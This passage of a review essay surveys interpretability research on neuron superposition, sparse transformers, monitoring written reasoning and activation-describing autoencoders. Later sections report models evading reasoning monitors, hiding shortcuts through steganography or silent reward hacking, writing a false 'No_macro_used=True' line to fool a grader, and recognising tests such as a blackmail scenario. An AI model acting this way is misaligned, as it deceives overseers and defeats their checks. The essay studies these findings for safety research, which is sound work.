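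The superposition hypothesis explains such neurons by proposing that a network represents more features than it has neurons. Suppose a network has to store three features in two neurons whose activations can be positive or negative. It can give the features directions 120 degrees apart. A later part of the network reads feature 1 by measuring how far the activations point along direction 1 and treating negative results as zero. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the reading is 1. If only feature 2 is present, the measurement is cos 120° = −0.5, so the reading is correctly set to 0. If both are present, the reading is 0.5 instead of 1. But if each feature occurs independently on 1 percent of inputs, two or more occur together on only about 0.03 percent, so the network can represent the third feature with few errors. Anyone who looks at a single neuron, however, sees it respond to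 unrelated features.

*Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated superposition directly in small artificial networks, but only suggested that it happens in practice. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can also have several meanings without superposition. If two neurons represent two features along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, even though there are as many neurons as features and the directions do not overlap. A rotation would separate the features.

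Evidence from real image classifiers often fits both explanations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found curve detectors that fill gaps in the family of single-neuron detectors. The autoencoders also split some neurons with several meanings into simpler features. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an older classifier, principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, gave better explanations than neurons. This result is evidence against reading neurons one at a time, but it doesn't support superposition, because principal components are at right angles to one another and so cannot outnumber the neurons.

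### Cammarata's case against superposition

Cammarata, who now works at the AI startup Goodfire, helped find the examples that persuaded the field, and argues that he and others misread them. *Zoom In* showed a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. Cammarata and Olah, who found the circuit in 2019, thought the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the same structure. This is a serious objection because superposition only helps a network if something later separates the features.

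According to a report in MIT Technology Review, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises, he also thinks the car-and-cat neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Olah and colleagues had looked for a shared property and found none. Plain drawings of a V would be a good test of the new reading.

Cammarata blames the unreadable late layers of InceptionV1 on its architecture, which made those layers overflow, and on weak tools that made the problem look worse. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that other researchers had since introduced to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 percent in the new version.

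Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. The small versions should have been the least legible if networks pack unrelated features together when they run out of neurons. A small network had one neuron for cars in general, and a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

This is better evidence than a reinterpretation of old pictures, because superposition seems to predict the opposite. The retrained networks show that a classifier of this size can work without arbitrary mixtures, but because they are different networks, they don't show what caused the mixtures in the original. Cammarata answers that he also retrained the original design and followed its least legible neurons as they developed, and that they came to respond to related features. However, his explanation concerns the late layers, while the missing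 curve detectors were in the early ones.

For language models, Cammarata relies on audits of Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its neurons differ from the simple ones in the original transformer. Each computes two weighted sums of the residual stream h and multiplies them:

activation = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

Here g and u are lists of weights, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. If g · h is 4, the activation is about 7.9 when u · h is 2 and about −7.9 when u · h is −2. A positive activation adds the neuron's output vector to the residual stream and a negative one subtracts it, so the two signs can serve different functions. Cammarata calls each sign a pole.

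He estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. The share of neurons with one main job at each pole would be lower, about 81 percent if the two poles were independent. He reports similar findings for models with up to trillions of weights.

He argues that much of what looks like a mixture of meanings in a neuron developed from one original meaning. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization. The example is convincing because copies of the model saved during training show each meaning developing from the last. Without that history, the explanation is too easy to apply, since people can find a connection between almost any two things. One safeguard would be to mix pairs of meanings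 from the same neuron with pairs from different neurons and test whether raters can tell them apart.

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 percent figure depends on judgments about how weak an activation must be for the auditor to ignore it and what counts as one thing. For instance, the weak activations of a neuron for the *Titanic* include other voyages and steam engines. An automated tool had also assigned this neuron unrelated functions, but it analyzed only the preceding text, and in many of those passages the neuron was predicting that the next word would be "boat".

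The rise from 1.7 percent in 2023 to 90 percent in 2026 therefore can't be read as a measure of better tools, because the models and the standard for calling a neuron interpretable changed too.

### Goodfire's tests of neuron descriptions

A companion paper from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, November 2026), applies stricter tests to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The paper describes three ways neurons could be hopeless to interpret: they might have no identifiable role of their own, they might react strongly to too many different things, or they might be impossible to describe precisely enough to predict their behaviour.

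They began with ablation, setting the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen experts to zero on each forward pass. The loss rose by 2.9 percent. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so a description needs to fit only those activations to cover most of what the neuron does. The rise in loss is not negligible, though. On the hypothetical loss curve from the earlier compute example, training with about 25 percent less compute would raise the loss by the same amount.

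To find out what a neuron does, the researchers traced which earlier neurons activate it and which later parts use its output, then grouped the occasions that involved the same connections. They call each group a mode. Most neurons had one mode, or one far more influential than the others. This procedure is less open to creative interpretation than reading a list of passages, because two uses count as the same only if they involve the same connections. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

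AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a description of each. Given only the description, a second model judged whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text. In another test, a model estimated the neuron's activation at each token in passages where it is strongly active. Replacing the ablated neuron with these estimates undid 73 percent of the damage that could be undone. The descriptions could also be used to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

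The 95 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most random passages have nothing to do with a given neuron. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage in a thousand and the judge is wrong 5 percent of the time on both active and inactive passages. Among a million passages, the judge correctly flags 950 and wrongly flags about 50,000, so fewer than 2 percent of its flags are right. A harder test would use passages that nearly fit the description. The 73 percent figure is more informative because it measures the effect on the model's predictions, but it covers only one neuron at a time. It does not measure how well the model would work if simulations replaced thousands of neurons together.

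### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron may respond to several unrelated things and still have the same effect on the output each time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the example of a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron raises the score of the token "John", though someone who looked only at the inputs would probably call it polysemantic. An automated description of when this neuron is active did not mention the name.

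Shone and Dunlap looked at the vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. When they moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. Facts were more spread out, so researchers usually have to change many neurons before the model gets a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to that fact.

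This weakens one of the main arguments against neurons, but it assumes that an output vector has a stable meaning, which may not hold. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. He searched for vectors with these properties, so the results do not show that a model's own neurons work this way. They do show that doubling a vector can change its effect on later layers instead of only strengthening it. Adding vectors together can also change their effect, and several neurons usually write to the stream at once.

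### Larger models need more neurons

The 92.2 percent figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tests whether it holds for others, using 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. For each model, the experimenters allowed loss to rise by up to Goodfire's 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons the model had to keep on each token.

In all four families of dense models (ones without experts), the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

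| Family | Range of sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For a reader, the number of neurons matters more than the share. Reading descriptions of 286,000 neurons at one second each would take 79 hours for a single token. The comparison is slightly unfair to large models because their loss is lower, so an allowance of 2.9 percent is smaller in absolute terms. Explaining one behaviour also does not require every neuron that supports the general quality of a prediction. Still, readable parts alone do not make a large model easier to understand than a small one.

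The post also questions Goodfire's figure of 7.8 percent, which leaves out a shared expert that processes every token. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, but they kept every neuron in the shared expert. When the shared expert is included, their rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons. If all the neurons are ranked together, 12 percent are enough. The model is still sparse by this count, though less so than the original figure suggests.

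Routing can also make neurons look more specialised than they are. If an expert receives only legal text, its neurons will seem to specialise in legal words, even if they would respond to other text too. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping of tokens with one from k-means, a standard method for grouping similar items. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent specialisation came from sorting the tokens before measuring. The experimenters have not run this check on the Goodfire model, and they don't assume it would give the same result, because that model's router depends much less on which token it receives.

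All these figures also depend on the text used to measure them. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that an explanation proves its value in unfamiliar situations, and asks whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The post lists kinds of text on which Goodfire's methods should be tested: nonsense, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, attempts to get round a model's safety training, and invented patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt. This is reasonable, because an average over ordinary text is weak evidence about a malicious prompt, and neurons with one main function could have rare secondary functions that appear only in such prompts.

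### Readable neurons and an understood computation

Researchers disagree most sharply about how much this work contributes to understanding a model. *Media Monitor* reports the reactions to Cammarata's essay that MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but not a big change. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how important combinations of neurons are.

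Hilton's 0.01 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent can both be reasonable because labeling a neuron doesn't explain a computation, as the modular addition network showed.

Even if an explanation needed only labels, labelling 90 percent of neurons correctly would often not be enough. Suppose a behaviour depends on 20 neurons, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of having a correct label. The chance that all 20 do is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. Among 286,000 neurons, about 28,600 would have missing or wrong labels.

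The connections between neurons also need explaining. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out that readable units still have to communicate through a residual stream with far fewer entries than there are units. Their directions must overlap, so one unit can have a large connection to an unrelated one. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

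Small overlaps between neurons' directions can add up. In a stream with 4,096 entries, two random directions typically overlap by 1/√4096, or about 0.016. If 1,000 unrelated neurons each write to the stream with strength 1, a later neuron typically picks up a stray signal of roughly √1000 × 0.016, or about 0.5, which is half the size of a genuine signal from one neuron. Training presumably arranges the directions better than chance, but anyone reading the weights has to work out which connections matter. Turner and colleagues study this problem in a one-layer transformer by scoring each connection on how much it changes the output and whether the change helps.

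Linsefors (2026) makes much the same distinction in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greatest, but not in the MLP neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. She also cites a method for splitting up a network's weights, which finds fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. Her view applies to well-trained models that are close to full capacity, since compression is unnecessary in a model with spare capacity.

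Researchers have few worked examples of computation with overlapping features. The post *computation in superposition two handcrafted models* builds one by hand, a network that recognises valid pairs of first names and surnames. A network trained on the same task only partly used the handcrafted mechanism. So Linsefors's view is plausible, and it would explain why neurons can be readable in a model whose residual stream is not.

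Readable neurons can be useful long before anyone has mapped a complete circuit or understood the whole network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap picked neurons that seemed relevant to harmful text and used them as detectors. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Readable neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that further training had hidden in a model.

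### Training with most weights set to zero

Developers might avoid part of the problem by training networks that are easier to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports the full experiments behind OpenAI's circuit for closing quotation marks. After every training step, the program sets all but the largest weights in each table to zero, and it gradually keeps fewer of them. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Spreading one concept over many neurons would use up too many of the few remaining connections.

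To measure legibility, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in Python, each with two possible next tokens, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task to a fixed standard. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on ordinary code. The quotation-mark circuit uses nine connections. Its two neurons and the channels it uses in one attention head have 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough to examine one by one.

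The researchers also found a circuit of seven nodes and four connections that determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two. A detector is active at every opening bracket, one attention head averages its activation over all the tokens so far, and another tests whether the average is high enough for a nested list. This method is flawed because the average also depends on the number of tokens. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10.

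Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would leave long nested lists half closed, and it did. Many circuits don't account for a model's mistakes, so correctly predicting a mistake is particularly good evidence for the circuit. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so they may average brackets too, but this doesn't prove that they do.

These circuits took about a day of a researcher's work each, and the researchers chose tasks that looked simple. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested the same kind of model without choosing a task. They took one non-zero weight at a time, set it to zero, and had a language model write a short Python rule for the places where the predictions changed. They then removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and separately everywhere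 except where it did not:

recovery = 1 − (rise in loss with the weight kept only where the rule applies) / (rise in loss with the weight removed everywhere)

The second experiment gives a similar quantity, called the inverse, which should be low. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If keeping it only where the rule applies leaves a rise of 0.0002, the recovery is 0.8. If keeping it only everywhere else leaves a rise of 0.0008, the inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, here 0.8, and a rule passes if it scores at least 0.75. A rule that applied everywhere would have perfect recovery, so the researchers rejected any that covered more than half of the text.

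| Model | Weights | Rule passes on the text it came from (%) | Passes on new text (%) | Passes reliably on ten new samples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Python model | sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Model of simple stories | sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Model of simple stories | dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m | dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Sparse training clearly helps, since the two story models have the same architecture but differ by a factor of six on the strictest test. But 85 percent of the surviving weights in the best model have no reliable short rule. Some of these weights hardly affect the loss, so there may be little to describe. Yet among the weights with large effects in the sparse models, only about a quarter passed. Even a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

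Making a model of a given size sparser reduces its capability, but increasing its size while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improves both capability and legibility. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They describe the sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the best models. They are also trying to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with translators between the two at each layer, so that the sparse model could be used to explain the dense one. The results are preliminary, and such a model would need the same checks as any other replacement model.

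### Eight active neurons per layer

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limit the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. Their model has five layers and was trained on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, and for each token the model keeps the eight largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

The researchers had a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, describe 100 random neurons from the model they were studying, then use each description to predict whether new passages would activate that neuron. It was right 86.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 60.5 percent for neurons in an ordinary dense model with the same loss. The circuits in the studied model were small. When it completes "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat", 11 neurons are enough to give that word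 95 percent of its normal probability. At most 50 neurons were enough to meet the same standard on 14 of 15 further prompts, and the median circuit had 12.

The dense model's low scores are hard to compare with Goodfire's results, which they seem to contradict, because the tests were very different. Goodfire studied neurons in a far larger model, used agents that could run experiments, and paid special attention to strong activations. Scoring both kinds of network with the same describer would show how much of the difference comes from the tools.

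Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models of different widths and limits, and fitted the loss with a simple formula:

loss ≈ 1.696 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015

Here a layer has 256 × M neurons, of which at most K can be active. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the predicted loss by about 3 percent, and making the layer about 2.3 times wider brings it back down. The researchers see this as a route to larger readable models. Less encouragingly, a fully dense model reached the same loss with 1,024 neurons per layer, an eighth as many. In very wide layers with a tight limit on active neurons, up to 22.9 percent of neurons stopped activating entirely. Nobody yet knows whether the formula holds beyond small models trained on children's stories.

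In an experiment in the same paper, the researchers produced something very like superposition by training a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to copy the outputs of a sparse layer with 8,192. Each dense neuron combined the work of about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron mixed body parts, time expressions and two unrelated patterns of verbs and adverbs, as the superposition hypothesis predicts when a network has too few neurons.

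Cammarata's small image classifiers also had limited capacity, but he found that their neurons represented broad concepts rather than arbitrary mixtures. The classifiers and the dense layer may differ because of what each had to learn. The classifiers could ignore the distinction between two kinds of car and accept a slightly higher loss. The dense layer had to reproduce every distinction the sparse layer made, so it could not save space by using broader concepts. A language model trained to predict every detail of its text might be closer to either case, and could well contain both kinds of neuron.

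## Written reasoning and computation that is never written down

Developers train many current language models to work through a problem in text before they answer. An overseer can read and follow this text without special tools, whereas researchers have to describe a neuron or a circuit in words before anyone can read it. The text is also brief compared with the arithmetic behind it, and an experimenter can change one step and see whether the answer changes. Written reasoning can therefore be a legible part of a model's computation if the answer depends on its content, although the activations that produce each word remain opaque.

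### When a model needs the text

Within one pass through a transformer, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, even when attention brings it from another position. If a model has n pairs of layers, the chain of dependent steps from the prompt to the first output token can't be longer than n pairs, however long the prompt is. A result from the last layer can return to the first only if the model outputs it as a token, which then becomes part of the input. After k written tokens, the longest possible chain, in pairs of layers, is

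(k + 1) × n

Suppose a model has 60 pairs of layers and a puzzle takes 200 steps, each of which depends on the one before and needs at least one pair. The model can't carry out all the steps in one pass, so it has to write something down before it answers. Three tokens would be enough in principle, because they allow four passes, and 4 × 60 is 240. The text can therefore be necessary and still leave out most of the steps.

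A model can do many tasks in a single forward pass, without writing down any steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 this way, then described a method taught in school, which it had not used. On tasks like this, the written reasoning may play no part in producing the answer, so the model might give the same answer with different reasoning or none.

Even necessary text can mislead a reader if the model encodes information in its choice of words, which researchers call steganography. A passage with 100 places where either of two synonyms would do can store 100 bits, enough for a 30-digit number, and still look ordinary.

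The limit on steps also assumes that each token goes through each layer once. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses "recurrent depth", a technique in which a model runs the same layers several times before it outputs a token. If the 60 pairs in the example ran ten times per token, the model would run 600 pairs in sequence before each token, and it could solve the 200-step puzzle without writing anything.

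### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

Monitorability is how well a person or another model can detect what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's system card, the safety document that accompanied GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with its previous models. Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of output, so shorter outputs probably don't fully explain the decline.

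Astra also controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol, scoring 60.9 percent compared with 16.1 percent, according to the news site Forkast. Tests of this kind ask a model to solve a problem while following instructions about its reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. A model that can keep a topic out of its reasoning when asked might also do so unasked.

OpenAI concludes that models of the Astra class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so the finding is about ability. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. This result is reassuring only to the extent that the tests detect violations without relying on the model's written reasoning.

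OpenAI has seen no evidence of steganography, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. This inference is sound if hard problems need written reasoning and the text means what it appears to mean. The evidence for the second premise is weak, because a successful code would look like ordinary prose. A more direct test would be to replace the reasoning with a paraphrase and check whether the model still solves the problem, since paraphrasing would scramble a code based on synonyms. The first premise becomes weaker if recurrent depth lets a model do more computation between tokens. Tasks that need less written reasoning could then include some that are hard for people.

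Developers may also miss such abilities because nobody has built a test for them yet. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its written reasoning better than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test did not exist.

### Training on written reasoning at Google

Training can also make written reasoning less informative if what a model writes while working affects its reward. Cheng quotes an estimate of this effect from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small existing training run, which was not part of any production model, for signs of shortcuts, or reward hacks, which are ways to score well without doing the task as intended.

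Over the course of training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61 percent less frequent. Meanwhile, features of the solutions that Google associates with shortcuts became 26 percent more common. At the start, the model took 11.2 percent of its shortcuts without mentioning them, and by the end it took 36.4 percent of them silently. If those features track the number of shortcuts, a model that began with 1,000 of them would have changed as follows:

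| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentions | 888 | 801 |
| Silent shortcuts | 112 | 459 |
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |

On these figures, silent shortcuts quadrupled, while openly mentioned ones fell by only about 10 percent. The use of suspicious words fell by more than half, perhaps because the model discussed each shortcut more briefly. An overseer who counted those words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk, although it had grown.

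Google also looked at a comparable run in which it hid the reasoning from the grading process. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the decline.

A simple calculation shows how training on the reasoning can have this effect. Suppose a solution earns 1 point if it passes the tests and loses 0.5 if the reasoning mentions a shortcut. If an honest solution passes 60 percent of the time and a shortcut passes 95 percent, the average scores are 0.60 for the honest solution, 0.45 for a shortcut that the reasoning mentions, and 0.95 for one that it doesn't. Training strengthens whatever scores best, so it favours the unmentioned shortcut even if the model has no intention to deceive. Many shortcuts also take little working out, so a model can still carry them out after it stops writing about them.

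### Turning an activation into a paragraph

If a model can leave something out of its written reasoning, an overseer may want to look for it in the activations. A linear probe can find only what its designer thought to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic that turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, without anyone having to specify what to look for. The method does not divide the model into features or trace a circuit.

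The method uses two further models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The researchers take the residual stream at one token, usually about two-thirds of the way through the layers, and scale it to length 1. They insert this vector, h, into the first copy's prompt, where a token's starting vector would normally go. The first copy then writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens. The second copy, which keeps only the layers up to the point where h came from, reads the description and produces a vector ĥ. It never sees h. The reward for the description is

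−‖h − ĥ‖²

If "a poem about an animal" leads to a squared error of 0.5 and "a poem about to rhyme with rabbit" leads to 0.3, training makes descriptions like the rabbit one more likely. At the same time, training adjusts the second copy to rebuild activations more accurately from the descriptions it gets.

The first copy has never received a mid-layer activation as input, so at first it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore start by training both copies on summaries of the text leading up to each token, written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. After this stage, the pair explains 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations. The main training raises this to between 60 and 80 percent, leaving at least a fifth unexplained.

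The reward does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The summaries and a penalty for drifting too far from the model's initial way of writing seem to prevent this. To check for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. This made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

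The second copy also makes an intervention possible. Claude Opus 4.6 completes the couplet about the man who grabbed a carrot with "rabbit", as Haiku did. The description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, rebuilt a vector from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's activation at that point. When the added vector was strong enough, this worked about half the time, and the line then usually ended in "mouse" or "house". The edit did not always produce a coherent new plan, and one completion read "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The experiment still shows that the description captured something the model uses.

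### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method while auditing Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian well before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language long before the model used it and hardly mentioned others. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. These examples are strong support because they exist independently of the descriptions that led the researchers to look for them.

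In another test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the experimenters had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later used that stored answer. An attribution graph confirmed this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model processed the problem, and they outweighed the feature for the tool's result. An overseer who read only the transcript could see that the model had not used the tool's result, but not where 491 came from.

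Some descriptions in this case also referred to deception. These appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers think the model registered the discrepancy but did not plan to deceive. This interpretation is plausible, but it depends on the details of the descriptions, which are often wrong.

In a third experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a line of code in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, showed that even numbers earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the code, it always gave an odd one. The descriptions referred to the reward, so the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in them and applied the resulting difference at a single token of the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than it did after a random change. This is better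 evidence than the rhyme experiment because the edit did not name the intended output, so it could not have worked simply by making the word "odd" or a particular number more likely.

The method also revealed apparent reasoning about grading in Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. The model was told not to use macros, which are stored sequences of commands, but it used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. According to the descriptions, this line was meant to mislead a grader, though the model wrote nothing about a grader. The false line is suspicious by itself, but the descriptions are the only evidence for that motive.

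### Fluent descriptions that are false

The descriptions often contain invented details. For the carrot poem, one description referred to an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", which did not exist. Training rewards the first copy for helping the second rebuild the activation, and a false detail can help if it is approximately right. For a text about Korean historical records, naming a chronicle that the text never mentions may still help the second copy produce a vector closer to the right one.

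Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to split descriptions into separate claims and compare each with the original text. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were still related to the subject. True claims were also more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore trust repeated themes more than single details. When they deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim harmed the reconstruction more on average than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with further training.

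These checks work because anyone can compare the claims with the text. But an overseer most wants to know whether claims such as "the model suspects a test" are true, and nobody can check those against the text. A description might reliably report the subject of a passage but not how the model interprets it. Independent evidence, such as the training data or the attribution graph, is therefore more valuable than further agreement with the text.

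Asking the describing model direct questions does not solve the problem. The researchers also trained versions to answer questions about an activation, but these confidently made things up, and simple rewordings of the question changed their scores by about ten percent. In one case, the model under study had been asked about bypassing electronic locks, and the answering model invented a reason involving memorable brand names. A question can also suggest its own answer, which makes a false reply harder to spot. The Russian descriptions are more convincing partly because nobody had asked about Russian.

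### Models that recognise a test

A safety test is less informative if the model behaves well because it recognises the test. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair, and the researchers check whether it blackmails him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle and mentioned no suspicion in its written reasoning, but one description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

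To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response, described the activation at each, and had a grading model check the descriptions for references to a test. They marked a transcript as aware if at least one description contained such a reference. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they marked more than 5 percent of transcripts as aware. In seven of those ten, the evaluated model never wrote that it suspected a test.

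Two authors graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97 percent of them. But even a low error rate per description could falsely flag many transcripts, because each transcript has 50 descriptions and one false alarm is enough to flag it. If the grading model wrongly flagged 1 percent of descriptions, independently of one another, it would flag 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent, of transcripts. Ordinary coding sessions provide a better check. Only 2 of 50 transcripts were flagged, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. With so small a sample, the true rate in such sessions could plausibly be over 10 percent, so an evaluation that only just exceeds 5 percent shows little.

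The researchers got stronger evidence by changing the activations and the prompts. In six evaluations, measured awareness rose when they added a vector for "this is a test" to the activations and fell when they subtracted it. They also had a model rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, for example by turning an exam question into a message from a chemist. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

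These results show that the measure moves in the right direction but doesn't give the probability that the model believes it is in a test. On the blackmail evaluation, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly wrote about being tested. The relevant sentences were a small part of a long response, so few of the randomly sampled tokens fell in them. Even the descriptions of tokens next to those sentences showed no sign of suspicion. An overseer should therefore read the text as well as the activations.

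Anthropic's more recent audits check whether a model's awareness of being tested is connected to its actions. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced two versions of one underlying model in November. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the system card describes an investigator who examines each audit transcript with interpretability tools and a judge who scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score on 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1.

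cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The objection is fair. A score of 6 could describe a model that refused to do harm because it suspected a test, or one that did harm because it assumed the scenario was fictional, and an overseer should react very differently to the two. Suppressing the awareness and running the same scenarios again would help to tell them apart.

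### An audit with a known answer

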